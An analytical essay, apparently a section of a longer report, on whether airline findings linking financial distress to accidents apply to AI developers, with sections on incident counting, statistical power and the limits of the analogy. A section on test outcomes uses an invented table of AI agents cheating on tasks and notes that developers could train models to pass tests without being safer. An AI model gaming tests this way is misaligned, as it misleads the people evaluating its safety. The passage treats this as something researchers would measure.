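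Missed targets, as well as threats to survival, may affect how much risk a developer takes. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's annualised revenue in October was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Theory usually predicts more risk-taking after a missed target, but Madsen's results for airlines far below target suggest the opposite. The airline research therefore does not firmly predict whether a large shortfall would lead an AI developer to take more risk or less.

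### Would smaller developers be the more dangerous ones?

Among airlines, the link between low profits and accidents appeared mainly at smaller companies. Some of the possible reasons apply to AI. MiniMax's losses suggest that smaller developers need to raise capital, and they probably find it harder to do so than larger ones. They also get less attention from journalists and outside evaluators, and can face lighter regulation. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 required developers of models trained with the most computing power to report critical safety incidents, but only those with yearly revenue above $500 million had to publish a safety framework.

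Rose measured how much an airline's accident risk changes with its profits, not which airlines do the most harm. A crash at a small airline could be nearly as deadly as one at a large airline, because the number of deaths depends on the aircraft and not on the size of the fleet. The harm from an AI failure, however, may depend heavily on how capable the model is, and the largest developers usually build the most capable models.

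Suppose a small developer's model has a 2% chance of a serious failure that would cost $1 billion, and a large developer's has a 1% chance of one that would cost $20 billion. The small developer's model is twice as likely to fail, but its expected harm is $20 million, compared with $200 million for the large developer's. If financial distress raised the small developer's risk by 50% and the large one's by only 10%, expected harm would rise by $10 million at the small developer and $20 million at the large one. A regulator that followed the airline pattern and watched only small, struggling developers would miss the developer with the greater expected harm.

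Small developers could still matter a great deal if they copied or obtained powerful models cheaply. The harm a company could do would then depend less on its size, and the airline pattern would become more relevant.

AI developers of every size have no minimum standard to meet, so they have more room to cut back on safety than airlines bound by FAA rules. If Groff is right that oversight may weaken the link between financial distress and accidents, the airline estimates could understate the effect of financial pressure in AI, though nobody has measured how much FAA oversight reduced those estimates.

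### What a comparable study would need

A study like Rose's has to count harmful events, which requires a definition as precise as aviation's. Sean McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database, which he described in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), on aviation. The database is useful for helping developers avoid repeating failures, but it relies heavily on news coverage, so a famous company's failures are more likely to appear than an obscure one's. A count based on it could make the largest developers look most dangerous merely because reporters cover them more.

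Researchers would also need a measure of use, and AI has no natural unit like an airline's departures. Suppose one developer's models answer a billion short questions a month, and another's complete ten million tasks as agents, systems that act on their own for hours. If each developer has ten harmful incidents that month, the second developer's rate per use is 100 times as high. But if each agent task lasts as long as 100 questions, their rates per hour are equal.

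Common reporting rules matter because a developer that looks harder for failures will find more of them. If OpenAI doubled its monitoring, it could appear twice as dangerous even if its systems had not changed. FAA incident counts had the same problem. An AI study would need a category of event that developers could not easily hide or overlook.

The number of companies also matters. Rose studied 35 airlines. By the rough formula used earlier, an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as hers requires about 1,450 accidents. AI developers' margins vary much more than airlines' did. If the standard deviation of their margins were 60 percentage points, instead of the airlines' 7.6, about 23 events would be enough by the same formula.

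That number is misleadingly small because the formula assumes that events are independent and that companies differ in no other way that matters. A study of only Anthropic and OpenAI could mistake the effects of differences in their models, customers, staff or safety policies for the effect of margins. Rose's coefficient is also unreliable for margins as extreme as OpenAI's −109%. It would imply nearly three times as many accidents as at a company breaking even, but no airline could have kept flying for long with such a margin.

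Comparing each developer with itself over time would remove some of these differences, as it did for airlines. But an AI developer may replace its main model within months, while an airline flies much the same aircraft in good years and bad ones. OpenAI's margin improved by 41 points between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because of newer models. If its incident rate had also changed, researchers could not have told whether the improved finances or the newer models were the cause.

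Stamolampros's use of fuel prices suggests a better design. The price of computing power rented at short notice changes for reasons mostly outside any one developer's control, and a rise hurts developers that rent this way more than those with their own data centres. Researchers could compare how the two groups responded to a price rise, using the number of days spent testing each model or the share of computing power given to safety teams. They would learn whether scarcity reduces safety work, but not whether harm followed. They would also need developers to disclose those figures, which developers mostly do not do.

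### Cheating rates as an outcome

Tests of AI models produce far more events to count than accident records do. Suppose an independent tester gave AI agents from four invented developers the same tasks and counted how often each agent cheated.

| Developer and model | Developer's operating margin | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| A | −100% | 2% |
| B | −5% | 30% |
| C, first model | 10% | 5% |
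| C, second model | 10% | 45% |
| D | 25% | 10% |

Testing models directly would have advantages over using incident reports as an outcome measure, because the tester would know how many runs each model made and would not depend on developers to report their own failures. The results, however, would resemble airline incidents more than accidents, because an agent that cheats in a test has not harmed anyone. A developer could also train its models to do well in the tests without making them safer elsewhere.

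Figures like these could not show whether finances matter. Developer A has by far the worst margin, yet its model cheated least. Developer C's two models differ by 40 percentage points, although the same company, with the same finances, made both. Four developers can be ranked by cheating in 24 ways, so a ranking that exactly matched or exactly reversed their financial ranking would occur by chance one time in twelve. Such tests would be more useful if they covered many more developers and were repeated over several years, so that researchers could see whether a developer's models got worse after its finances did.

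### How far to trust the analogy

Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, wants AI developers to copy the layers of safeguards used in aviation and nuclear power, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. The airline research gives a reason to take that comparison seriously. In both aviation and AI development, safety work costs money now and prevents rare losses later, customers cannot inspect it, and a company can cut it for a long time without visible harm. Cohn and Wardlaw found a similar pattern in workplace injuries, which makes it less likely that the link between financial distress and accidents is specific to airlines.

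The strongest reason to doubt that the airline findings apply to AI developers is that airlines do not design their aircraft. An airline buys a type that the FAA has already certified, then decides how well to maintain it and train its crews. An AI developer designs the model, decides when it is ready and often runs it for customers, so it acts as both manufacturer and airline. Most of the airline evidence concerns maintenance and training, so it is of little use for predicting how financial pressure affects the decision to release a model, which may be the most dangerous decision an AI developer makes. Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX suggests that profitable companies can also make this kind of decision badly.

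A flaw in an AI model can also affect more people than a neglected aircraft engine, because every copy of the model has the flaw, while the engine endangers only the aircraft carrying it. The airline studies estimate small percentage changes in the frequency of limited accidents, and these estimates cannot be converted into the probability of a failure that affects millions of users at once.

Aviation's safeguards also took decades to build, and investigators designed many of them after crashes. Robinson's objection to trial and error therefore applies to part of the history he recommends. AI developers could adopt aviation's reporting systems, independent investigators and practice of not relying on any single safeguard, but learning what to guard against from crashes, as aviation did, would be unsafe if one of the early AI failures might be too large to recover from.
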